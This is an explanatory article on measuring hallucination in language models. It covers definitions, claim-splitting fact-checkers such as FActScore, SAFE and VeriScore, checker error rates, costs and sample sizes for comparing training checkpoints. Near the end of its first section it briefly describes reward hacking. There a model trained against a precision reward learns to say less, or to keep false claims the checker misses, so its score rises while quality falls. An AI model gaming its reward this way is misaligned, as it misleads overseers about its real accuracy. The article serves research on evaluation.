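# Measuring hallucination during the training of language models, and why hard detection limits training against it

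## What counts as a hallucination, and what training needs from a measurement

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact, such as an invented court case or a wrong date of birth. To train models to hallucinate less, developers need a measurement procedure that can separate false statements from true ones quickly and many times over. For factual statements, such procedures tend to be slow, expensive and unreliable. This limits training against hallucination but does not prevent it, since researchers had partial success with such training in 2025 and 2026. How much it limits training depends on what people count as a hallucination and on what each kind of training needs from the measurement.

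### Definitions

Published definitions of hallucination cover false statements but differ on what else they include. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) more broadly counts any statement without qualifying language that a human expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified. A true sentence with an inadequate source is a hallucination only under the broader definition.

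A bigger difference is the reference against which a statement is judged, usually either a text the user supplied or the world at large. In one example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark from Meta, a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where the Games took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" is correct about the world but contradicts the document. *HalluLens* calls this an intrinsic hallucination, meaning one that conflicts with the input. In another example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Games, although Paris has since held them. *HalluLens* classifies this false answer under "factuality" rather than as a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. It reserves the term extrinsic hallucination for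 output that is inconsistent with the training data, such as a description of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

The distinction is sound in principle but hard to apply, because hardly anyone outside the developing company can search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, so in practice they check against a record of the world. For training, it makes more sense to count falsehoods about the world as hallucinations too, and to name the reference each time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) requires evaluators to specify the reference world, the visible inputs and the policy for conflicts between sources before calling anything a hallucination. In the Mars example, "Paris" becomes the right answer if the policy changes from following the document to following the facts about the world.

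A checker is any procedure, human or automatic, that labels a claim or an answer true or false. Checking takes more work when the reference is the world than when it is a supplied document, because somebody or something must first find the evidence.

Abstaining, or declining to answer (for example, by saying "I don't know"), is not hallucination. OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show the difference. The model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Their accuracy is nearly equal, but the newer model's error rate is about two thirds lower. Much of that reduction came from abstaining more often, since the share of wrong answers among attempted questions fell less, from 76% to 54%. Both ways of calculating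 the error rate are legitimate, so a reader needs to know which one a reported hallucination rate uses.

Researchers often fail to separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that work on hallucination should keep it separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Kim and colleagues also re-tested 14 existing methods, and the detection methods among them flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident false ones. A detector can therefore score well on a test set containing both kinds of answer mainly by flagging the hedged ones, which readers could recognize without it.

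Lying is also a separate matter, because it depends on what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and intends the listener to accept it as true. Checking an answer against an encyclopedia can reveal that it is false, but not whether the model lied or was mistaken.

### Counting false statements

These definitions work best on short answers that contain one fact, but most answers are longer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues observe that responses with several vague claims make hallucination harder to define and measure. They avoid the problem in their own theory by treating a whole response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. That is reasonable in a proof, but anyone grading real answers still faces the problem.

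Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, collects cases from earlier studies that show why hallucination is hard to define. Readers disagreed about whether a basketball report's claim about a team's "frontcourt" was accurate, because some took the word to mean three players and others two. A tourist text called an attraction "close" when it was 10 km away. Another basketball report said that the Grizzlies' leading scorer had 18 points and then that Isaiah Thomas added 15, which he did, but for the other team. Reiter would count the statement about Thomas as a hallucination because it leaves most readers with a false belief, but a checker that compares each sentence with the box score would pass it. Hallucinations also vary in severity. In a summary of a medical consultation, a false report that the patient was vomiting can change the treatment, while the same mistake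 about the patient's wife probably will not.

Evaluators usually measure hallucination in a long answer by splitting it into claims, each a single statement that a checker can assess by itself. Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims, 3 of them false. The claim-level hallucination rate is 3 out of 20, or 15%. Factual precision, the share of claims that are supported, is 85%. The answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain any falsehood, so for this one answer it is 100%. If the model corrects two of the three errors, the claim-level rate drops to 5% but the answer-level rate stays at 100%.

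Now suppose the model instead cuts the biography to its 5 safest claims, all true. Both rates fall to 0%, a perfect score, although the reader has lost 12 true statements along with the 3 false ones. The loss shows up only in a third measure, the detail level, which is the number of supported claims and falls from 17 to 5. A measurement of hallucination that ignores detail level will always score the shorter biography as better.

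Even the count of 20 depends partly on how the checker divides sentences into claims. "She won the 1987 prize for her second novel" could be one claim or three: that she won the prize, that she won it in 1987, and that she won it for her second novel. If she never won the prize, all three are false. For the same biography, a checker that splits the sentence then finds 5 false claims out of 22 (23%), while one that leaves it whole finds 3 out of 20 (15%).

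### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next word in passages from a very large collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually followed more probable. The loss, which training reduces, is the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model assigns to a passage x. Nothing in this formula represents whether a passage is true. As OpenAI points out, the text has no true/false labels, and the model sees only examples of fluent language. Kalai and colleagues prove that this training produces some errors even when the text contains none.

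Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same kind of loss but replaces the general text with example answers to prompts. The measurement can be used to choose these examples. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) had a model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts, ran an automatic fact-checker over them, and kept the answer to each prompt with the highest factual precision as the one to imitate. All the checking happened before training began, so a slow checker takes more time and money but does not hold up the training itself.

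Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, the loss falls when the model raises the probability of the better answer by more than that of the worse one, both relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. Chen and colleagues also built such pairs. From ten answers to a prompt, they picked the two with the widest gap in factual precision, provided the gap exceeded 10 percentage points and the lengths differed by no more than about 10%. More factual answers tend to be shorter, so without the length limit DPO trains the model to write briefly. This gave them 3,700 pairs, and the checker was again used only before training started.

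Reinforcement learning is different because the model writes new answers while it trains. Researchers call the model in this setting the policy, and each sampled answer a rollout. A scoring procedure gives every rollout a number, the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does this by comparison. It samples several answers to one prompt and, in the version that Chen and colleagues use, computes for each answer

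advantage = reward of the answer − average reward of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. For example, if four 20-claim biographies contain 3, 2, 5 and 2 false claims and the reward is factual precision, the rewards are 0.85, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.90. The average is 0.85, so the advantages, each reward minus the average, are 0, +0.05, −0.10 and +0.05. Subtracting the average cancels an error that lowers all four rewards equally, but not an error in only one answer. If the checker wrongly flags a single true claim in the second biography, that answer's advantage shrinks from +0.05 to about +0.01, so training reinforces it much less.

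### What a training signal needs

Mathematics and programming suit this method well. Once someone has written an answer key or a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code produces the expected output), each check takes very little time or money. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei describes this preparation as front-loading the work, and argues that a task is easier to train on the more closely it meets five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result has little noise, and solutions can be ranked by quality. Wei gives the essay as a contrasting example, because it can take longer to fact-check than to write.

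Grading some factual questions is much like grading arithmetic. SimpleQA, for example, has 4,326 questions with known answers to check replies against. Open-ended answers are harder to grade. Four biographies of one person may contain 80 different claims, and nobody can write an answer key in advance because nobody knows which claims the policy will make. Chen and colleagues find no consistent and precise method for verifying long answers, and they reject a language model's unaided judgement as a reward because the judge is itself prone to hallucination.

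Published evaluations face a milder version of the problem. Bang and colleagues list what a good hallucination benchmark needs: resistance to leaking into training data, relevance to real use, stable results that still separate one model from another, and reproducibility. Speed and price are not on the list, and they hardly need to be, because a developer runs an evaluation on a finished model or a few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and can wait a day for the result. A developer can also tolerate a one-off bill like the US$2,778.56 that Kalai and colleagues spent on one experiment with four models and the SimpleQA questions, mostly because the models reasoned at length before answering.

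Each reward must be computed within seconds, because the policy can't be updated until it is. Chen and colleagues started with a fact-checker that took about 2 minutes per answer, and their faster version takes under 5 seconds. They had about 4,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. If each prompt had eight rollouts, one pass would produce 32,000 answers. Checking them one after another would take about 44 days at the old speed and 44 hours at the new one. Running many checks in parallel shortens the wait, but each check still requires searches and language model calls, so the cost per rollout must also be low. Developers therefore look for a proxy, a quantity that is quick and inexpensive to measure, to use in place of the hallucination rate, and keep careful checking for auditing a small sample.

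The checker must also be accurate on what the current policy writes, which may differ from the answers used to validate it. Its accuracy is described by the detection rate, which is the share of false claims it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of true claims it flags. Suppose these are 80% and 5%. When 15% of the policy's claims are false, about three flags in four are correct. Once training has reduced the false share to 3%, only about one flag in three is correct, even though the checker has not changed. The kind of error can also change. Kim and colleagues note that as models learn to express uncertainty, the remaining errors are mostly confident ones, which are the hardest to detect from uncertainty in the output.

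Finally, the checker has to stay accurate when a model is optimised against it. Evaluations already face some of this pressure because, as Kalai and colleagues observe, developers choose data and methods by their scores. Reinforcement learning applies it directly, thousands of times. If the checker passes a certain kind of false claim (an accepted error), rollouts that contain it score higher than they should, and training makes them more common. A unit test with gaps has the same weakness, but a programmer can usually close a gap by adding a test. Training can go wrong even if the checker makes no errors. In the biography example, a checker that labels every claim correctly still gives the 5-claim version full marks, so rewarding factual precision alone encourages the policy to say less. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for falls.

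## How automatic fact-checking scores an answer, and where it errs

Most automatic checkers for long answers split the answer into claims, search for evidence on each one, have a language model judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and combine the verdicts into a score. An error at any step affects the score, and also the reward if developers use that score in training.

An invented sentence from a biography of Albert Einstein reads: "He won the Nobel Prize in 1922 for his theory of relativity and gave his Nobel lecture in Gothenburg." Einstein did win the prize. The year is arguable, because he received the 1921 prize in 1922. The reason is false, though many people believe it. He won mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect. The lecture was in Gothenburg, but short accounts of his life rarely mention it.

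### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern that later tools follow. They had models write biographies, which consist mostly of specific statements that can be checked against Wikipedia, and broke each biography into individual claims, or "atomic facts". ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones, which a single verdict per sentence would have hidden. An answer's FActScore is its factual precision, the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports. A model's score is the average over the answers in which it did not abstain. When people did the checking, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%.

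The score assumes that nobody can dispute whether a source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version built on open models, keeps all three assumptions. They hold reasonably well for biographies, but even the Einstein sentence does not fully fit them. People could argue about the year, and the score gives the false reason for the prize no more weight than the location of the lecture.

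SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) followed in 2024 and extended the method beyond biographies by searching Google instead of Wikipedia. It also added steps to replace vague references, such as "he" with "Albert Einstein", and to drop claims irrelevant to the question. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts up to 13 calls to models and search engines to check a single claim this way: two to rewrite and screen it, five to write search queries, five to run them and one for the verdict.

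In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that both tools extract everything, including opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names as it extracts claims. Three raters judged which list had the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, and they preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. However, the comparison left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money.

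FActScore would probably split the Einstein sentence into four claims: the prize, the year, the reason and the lecture. VeriScore might produce only two, because the year and the reason are details of one event, winning the prize.

Newer tools keep the general scheme but try to search less or read more. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up VeriScore. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text, skips the search when the model is already confident, and reads longer passages from documents instead of search snippets. EAVer trains one model to do the whole job and groups related claims so that one search can serve several. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval to check research reports (*DeepFact*, 2026). It summarises the documents it finds, then goes back to them with detailed questions. The older tools are still in use. *Only Say What You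 Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, now with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### Splitting the answer

The classic splitting error produces a claim without its context. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game." If that sentence is sent to a search engine without his name, it could refer to anyone in the cast. SAFE tends to make the opposite error and split too finely. It turned one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. When claims overlap like this, the final score counts one statement several times.

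Current models rarely distort an answer when they split it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 (3.2%) that made no sense without their context. *VetScore* (2026), which deals with veterinary answers, reports mostly minor faults in 11 of 120 text segments. Correcting these faults changed the average score over the whole sample by only 0.006.

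Choosing the same claims as a human annotator is harder. Zheng and colleagues tested several tools on FaStFact-Bench, a collection of long answers that people had annotated claim by claim. FActScore reached 31, VeriScore 47 and SAFE 57, where 100 means a perfect match with the human list of claims. They attribute the mismatch mostly to tools splitting the text into too many claims. Some of it may also come from their method of pairing claims by similar wording, which can miss a paraphrase.

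No claim size is right for every sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes judges that passed claims with several parts on evidence for only some of them. VeriScore's merged Einstein claim could cause this error, because a judge that finds plenty of evidence for the prize may pass the claim despite the false reason. But splitting a claim can also lose the link between its parts. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a 1968 karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. A checker can confirm the title and the reputation separately without establishing whether one led to the other. In the experiments of *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped when the evidence matched each sub-claim and the sub-claim labels were reliable, but it sometimes made verification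 worse when the evidence was coarse or the labels were noisy.

### Finding evidence

VeriScore uses the claim itself as the search query and gives the judge up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short snippet. For the Einstein sentence, snippets about his Nobel Prize may not mention Gothenburg, which leaves a true claim without support. The lecture's published title contains the words "theory of relativity", so the judge could mistakenly take it as evidence for the false reason. Zheng and colleagues use almost the same example for the year. A search brings up pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and the judge can easily confuse the two years.

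Missing evidence is much more common than contrary evidence. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using the search results that VeriScore had retrieved. They found 55% of the claims supported, 42% inconclusive and 2.8% contradicted. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore groups them with the inconclusive cases as "unsupported". In this sample, only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims conflicted with the evidence.

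One claim that VeriScore marked as unsupported was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The VeriScore paper reports that an extensive search found no evidence for or against it. Counting such a claim as a hallucination is defensible if the model presented it as fact without basis. But that is a different fault from stating something false, and a reward that treats the two alike also penalises true statements that are hard to look up.

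A fixed source such as Wikipedia has gaps too. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's statements that human checkers had marked as unsupported. A specific sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Checkers had marked another seven as unsupported because a page omitted something it should have mentioned if it were true. Three were the checkers' mistakes, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong. *Distill and Align Decomposition* notes that web search can also return pages whose time-sensitive facts were correct when written but are wrong now.

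### Judging each claim

A judge model without evidence has to rely on what it learned in training, and it may have learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the answer. This is likely with popular misconceptions such as the relativity prize. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge its own biographies without evidence, it accepted 90% of the facts, whereas human checkers had found 58% supported. When they gave it passages from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 65%. ChatGPT also overestimated the accuracy of InstructGPT's biographies (82% against 42.5%), so the error was not simply a bias towards its own writing.

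More recent models still accept many unsupported claims. Zheng and colleagues used FaStFact-Bench to test checkers on claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported. GPT-4.1 without search accepted 61% of these claims, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42%. Search did not reliably help. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, FActScore accepted 47%, VeriScore 50% and SAFE 66%, so SAFE did slightly worse with its many searches than GPT-4.1 did alone. EAVer accepted 36%. Zheng and colleagues were testing rivals to their own system, and they could count only claims that matched a human-annotated one, but the acceptance rates are too high for these details to explain fully.

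On research reports, the same tools made the opposite mistake. Huang and colleagues tested them on technical claims whose support is often spread over a whole paper. SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported claims and VeriScore 37%, a false-alarm rate of about 60% for each. When a snippet was inconclusive, the tools tended to label the claim "unsupported". SAFE was right on 55.9% of all claims and VeriScore on 52.5%, less than the roughly 60% that a checker would have scored by labelling every claim "supported". DeepFact-Eval reached 83.4% with the same underlying model, GPT-4.1, and 87.2% with GPT-5.

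SAFE was therefore too lenient on general answers and too strict on research reports, so its error rates on one kind of text do not apply to another.

### Combining the verdicts

A total score can be accurate even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted claims and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out. Suppose a checker accepts Einstein's prize, the year and the false reason for the prize, but rejects the true claim about Gothenburg. It reports 3 supported claims out of 4, although two of its verdicts are wrong. A perfect checker that also accepts the year would report the same total.

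In the FActScore study, the automatic score came within 2 percentage points of the human score for each of the three models being evaluated, when Min and colleagues picked the best variant for each one. The variant that used ChatGPT classified individual facts more accurately, but it overestimated the overall score because most of its errors went in the same direction. A variant built on a smaller model, LLaMA 7B, made more errors, but more of them cancelled out, so its score was closer to the human one for two of the three models. This kind of accuracy is good enough for ranking models, but it is less useful in reinforcement learning, where the reward has to distinguish between answers to the same prompt.

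Precision also needs a counterpart that rewards completeness. FActScore has none, and Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside it. SAFE introduced a combined measure, F1@K, which VeriScore adopted. If an answer has N claims, of which S are supported, then

precision P = S ÷ N

recall R = S ÷ K, but never more than 1

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

where K is the number of supported claims that counts as complete. With K = 20, a biography with 17 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.85, and one cut down to 5 true claims scores 0.40. With K = 5, the long biography scores 0.92 and the short one a perfect 1.00. The choice of K thus decides which of them is better.

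Nobody has a principled way to choose K. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare, so a model's score depends partly on how many claims the other models make. In the SAFE results that Bang and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 with K = 64 but 66.4 with K = 178. Counting claims also doesn't show which ones are missing. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is entirely accurate but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Adding twenty minor facts would improve its recall more than adding that one explanation.

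### Agreement with people and between metrics

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of hallucination metric, from simple word overlap to GPT-4 as a judge, on four datasets and 37 language models. GPT-4 agreed best with human labels, averaging 0.74 on a scale where random guessing gives 0.50 to 0.56 and 1 is perfect. Its scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 depending on the data. A classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.83 on one dialogue set but no better than chance, 0.49, on another.

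The metrics mostly correlated weakly or not at all with one another. Some seemed to agree only because they labelled every answer a hallucination, which looks accurate on a dataset where most answers are hallucinations. Kulkarni and colleagues call this apparent success a "mirage". Their data consist of dialogue and question answering, so the results are weak evidence about essays with dozens of claims.

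*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines ROUGE, a measure of word overlap between an answer and a reference answer that many researchers have used to label hallucinations. Three people judged 200 short answers by a Mistral model. Agreement with their labels was 0.72 for a model judge, GPT-4o mini, and 0.14 for ROUGE. The gap is much wider than it would be on ordinary answers, because the researchers picked cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Over the full question sets, ROUGE matched the judge's labels fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.81.

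ROUGE can still distort a hallucination rate badly. On one set of questions, the Mistral model's accuracy was 7.8% according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. ROUGE lowers the score of "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" because the reference answer is just "1813". It also gives a fairly high score to "23 episodes" when the correct answer is "24 episodes".

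Studies from 2026 have tested newer judges in several settings. *Why Don't You Know?* covers factual questions with known answers, and *Beyond Case Law* covers legal questions with official answers. In *DocScope*, judges check individual facts in answers about long documents, and in *FACTUM* they check citations in long answers. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* covers claims made by AI search tools.

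Several of these studies report kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If two checkers each mark 80% of claims as supported, they would agree on 68% by chance, so raw agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure.

| Study | Agreement among people | Judge against people |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Don't You Know?* | not reported | 98–100% |
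| *Beyond Case Law* | kappa 0.88 | 88% |
| *DocScope* | alpha 0.61 | 91% (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) |
| *FACTUM* | kappa 0.71 | kappa 0.68 |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | 88% | 82–95% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because their samples and definitions differ. Still, judges do best when they have a short correct answer to compare with, and they do well when given the relevant document. The much lower figures from Zheng and colleagues and from Huang and colleagues come from settings where the checker had to find its own evidence or work without any.

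Automatic judges can also be stricter than people. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted about 3% of those that people rejected. In the search study, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

### Human checkers and their price

All these comparisons treat human labels as the truth, but people make mistakes and disagree. Min and colleagues had two people check a tenth of their biographies, and the pairs agreed on 96% of facts for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. When Song and colleagues gave three annotators the same 50 claims and the same search results, all three agreed on 82% of them, with a kappa of 0.73.

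Expert material is much harder to check. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check research reports in their own fields and hid test claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists got 60.8% of the test claims right. About four in five of these claims contained a planted error, so the figure mostly measures how often experts catch such errors. The specialists then reviewed verdicts and evidence from three increasingly capable AI checkers, one after another, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Part of the gain may come from seeing the same claims again. The specialists resisted wrong AI verdicts far more often than they gave in to them, so they were not just deferring to the checkers.

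Faulty human labels can also make a checker look less accurate than it is. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 82.0% of the labels in an older dataset, Factcheck-Bench. After re-examining the disagreements, Huang and colleagues estimated its real accuracy at about 93%.

Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for checking by hand in 2023, at wages of $15 to $25 an hour. With 26 to 41 facts in a biography, that is 10 to 15 cents per fact. Huang and colleagues report that checking 944 claims from research reports took more than 400 hours, or about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds. At the $18 an hour that Song and colleagues paid their annotators, that would cost nearly $8 per claim, and specialists usually cost more. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. At the 2023 price for simple biographies, having people check a single training pass of 32,000 rollouts would cost $128,000.

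## How large a change a noisy measurement can show

A developer can test whether training is reducing hallucination by comparing two checkpoints with the same imperfect checker. If the checker's error rates are the same on both, the comparison is still valid, but a real improvement looks smaller than it is and takes a large sample to detect. If the error rates change between checkpoints, the measured hallucination rate can fall while the true rate stays the same.

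### How a checker's errors shrink a change

Let h be the true hallucination rate, s the checker's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. The checker flags a share s of the false claims and a share f of the true ones, so the measured rate m is

m = s·h + f·(1 − h) = f + (s − f)·h

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge answers. The second form shows that m cannot drop below f, even for a model that has stopped hallucinating. As long as s and f stay fixed, a change in h changes m by (s − f) times that amount.

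For example, with a checker that has s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, if the true rate falls 2 points, from 20% to 18%, the measured rate falls only 1.4 points, from 24.0% to 22.6%.

The measured level is also wrong, though this matters less for tracking progress. Here the checker overstates the rate because its false alarms on the many true claims outnumber the false claims it misses. With these error rates, it overstates any true rate below one third and understates any above. Different checkers can therefore give very different levels for the same system. In *Verify with Caution* (2025), human labels gave one summarisation system an error rate of 19.2%, while six automatic evaluators gave rates from 6.3% to 31.4%.

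Some checkers shrink measured changes far more than the one in the illustration. The accuracy figures that Huang and colleagues report for SAFE on research reports imply a detection rate of about 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.59, so the difference, s − f, is only about 0.19. A true fall of 2 points would be measured as a fall of about 0.4 points.

A judge can also look reliable because it rarely changes its verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it on only 31.9% of those that should have. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, kept its verdict on more than two in five of the edits that should have changed it.

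### How many prompts it takes

Measured rates also vary by chance, depending on which prompts are in the sample and which answers the model gives. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. As a rule of thumb, two measured rates must differ by about twice the standard error of their difference before a developer can attribute the gap to more than chance.

Suppose each checkpoint answers 300 different prompts with 20 claims per answer, or 6,000 claims in all. Those claims are not 6,000 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that knows little about a person will get many facts in that person's biography wrong. If the checker's labels for two claims in the same answer have a correlation of 0.3, then

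effective sample = 6,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 6,000 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 900 claims

The standard error is then about 1.4 points for each measured rate and about 2 points for the difference between them. The expected fall is only 1.4 points, so the developer usually can't tell it from chance. About one time in four, the better checkpoint will look worse. Someone who treated all 6,000 claims as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.8 points for the difference and think the fall was close to significant.

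Real evaluations have the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without an adjustment for related questions. The adjusted error was three times the unadjusted one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly twice as large on MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages. According to work by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Random sampling of answers adds more noise. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

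The developer can calculate in advance how large a sample is needed. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real change of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. Adapting Miller's sample-size formula to measured rates m₁ and m₂ from separate sets of prompts gives

effective claims per checkpoint = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [m₁(1 − m₁) + m₂(1 − m₂)] ÷ (m₁ − m₂)²

where 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5% and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For the fall from 24.0% to 22.6%, the result is about 14,300 effective claims, which takes about 4,800 prompts per checkpoint. Larger improvements need far fewer, because the required number depends on the square of the change. The last column of the table assumes that both checkpoints answer the same prompts and that their scores on those prompts have a correlation of 0.5.

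| True rate | Measured rate | Prompts per checkpoint, separate sets | Prompts per checkpoint, same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 18% | 24.0% to 22.6% | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| 20% to 15% | 24.0% to 20.5% | 740 | 370 |
| 20% to 10% | 24.0% to 17.0% | 170 | 90 |

With the original 300 prompts in separate sets, the true rate would have to fall by about 8 percentage points for the developer to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

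With separate sets of prompts, a perfect checker would need only about 2,000 prompts to detect the 2-point fall, because it would measure the full change. It would cost less in total even at twice the price per answer. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid human checkers, checking 2,000 answers costs $8,000 per checkpoint, and checking 4,800 costs about $19,000. With SAFE's error rates on research reports, the developer would need roughly 80,000 prompts.

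Even an inaccurate checker can show a large change. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trained models to decline questions about images when the image was blank or the wrong one. They used two judges to count the answers that treated such an image as valid evidence, and compared both judges with 420 human labels. The judges caught about 96% of these answers, but 40% of one judge's flags and just over half of the other's were false alarms. Before training, the first judge's rates ranged from 45% to 88% across models, and the second's from 70% to 98%. After training, both judges' rates were below 20% for every model, so the improvement was clear even though their starting rates differed widely.

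### Using the same prompts twice

Giving both checkpoints the same prompts costs nothing extra and makes the comparison more precise. Some prompts are harder than others. With separate sets, one checkpoint may happen to get more of the hard ones. With a shared set, both face the same difficulty, and subtracting one score from the other prompt by prompt removes much of that variation. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

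SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two checkpoints' rates, and r is the correlation between their scores on the same prompts. If r = 0.5, the standard error in the 300-prompt example drops from 2.0 to 1.4 points, and the number of prompts needed for 80% power halves, to 2,400. Successive checkpoints from one training run may well agree more closely than that about which prompts are hard, which would save more. The 300 prompts would still not be enough, since the expected fall and the standard error are now about the same size.

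Sampling several answers to each prompt also reduces noise. In an example of Miller's with right-or-wrong scores and questions of widely varying difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers could not cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions still adds variance. When checking is the main expense, the money is better spent on new prompts than on repeated answers to old ones, provided the developer has enough prompts. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which makes answers less random, just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour the developer is trying to measure.

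### Noise from the checkpoint itself

A larger sample gives a better estimate for one checkpoint, but that checkpoint may be unusually good or bad compared with its neighbours. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), measured this variation late in pretraining. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. The study also found that some tests have little sampling error but vary a lot between checkpoints, so adding questions would not make those tests much steadier.

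Heineman and colleagues compare this noise with a test's signal, which is the gap between the best and worst models' scores relative to the average. They measured how often a test ranks small models trained on different data in the same order as larger models trained on the same data. The ratio of signal to noise was a good guide to this, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise was a good guide alone. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints also helped, raising the share of pairs ranked correctly from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of all 30 tests.

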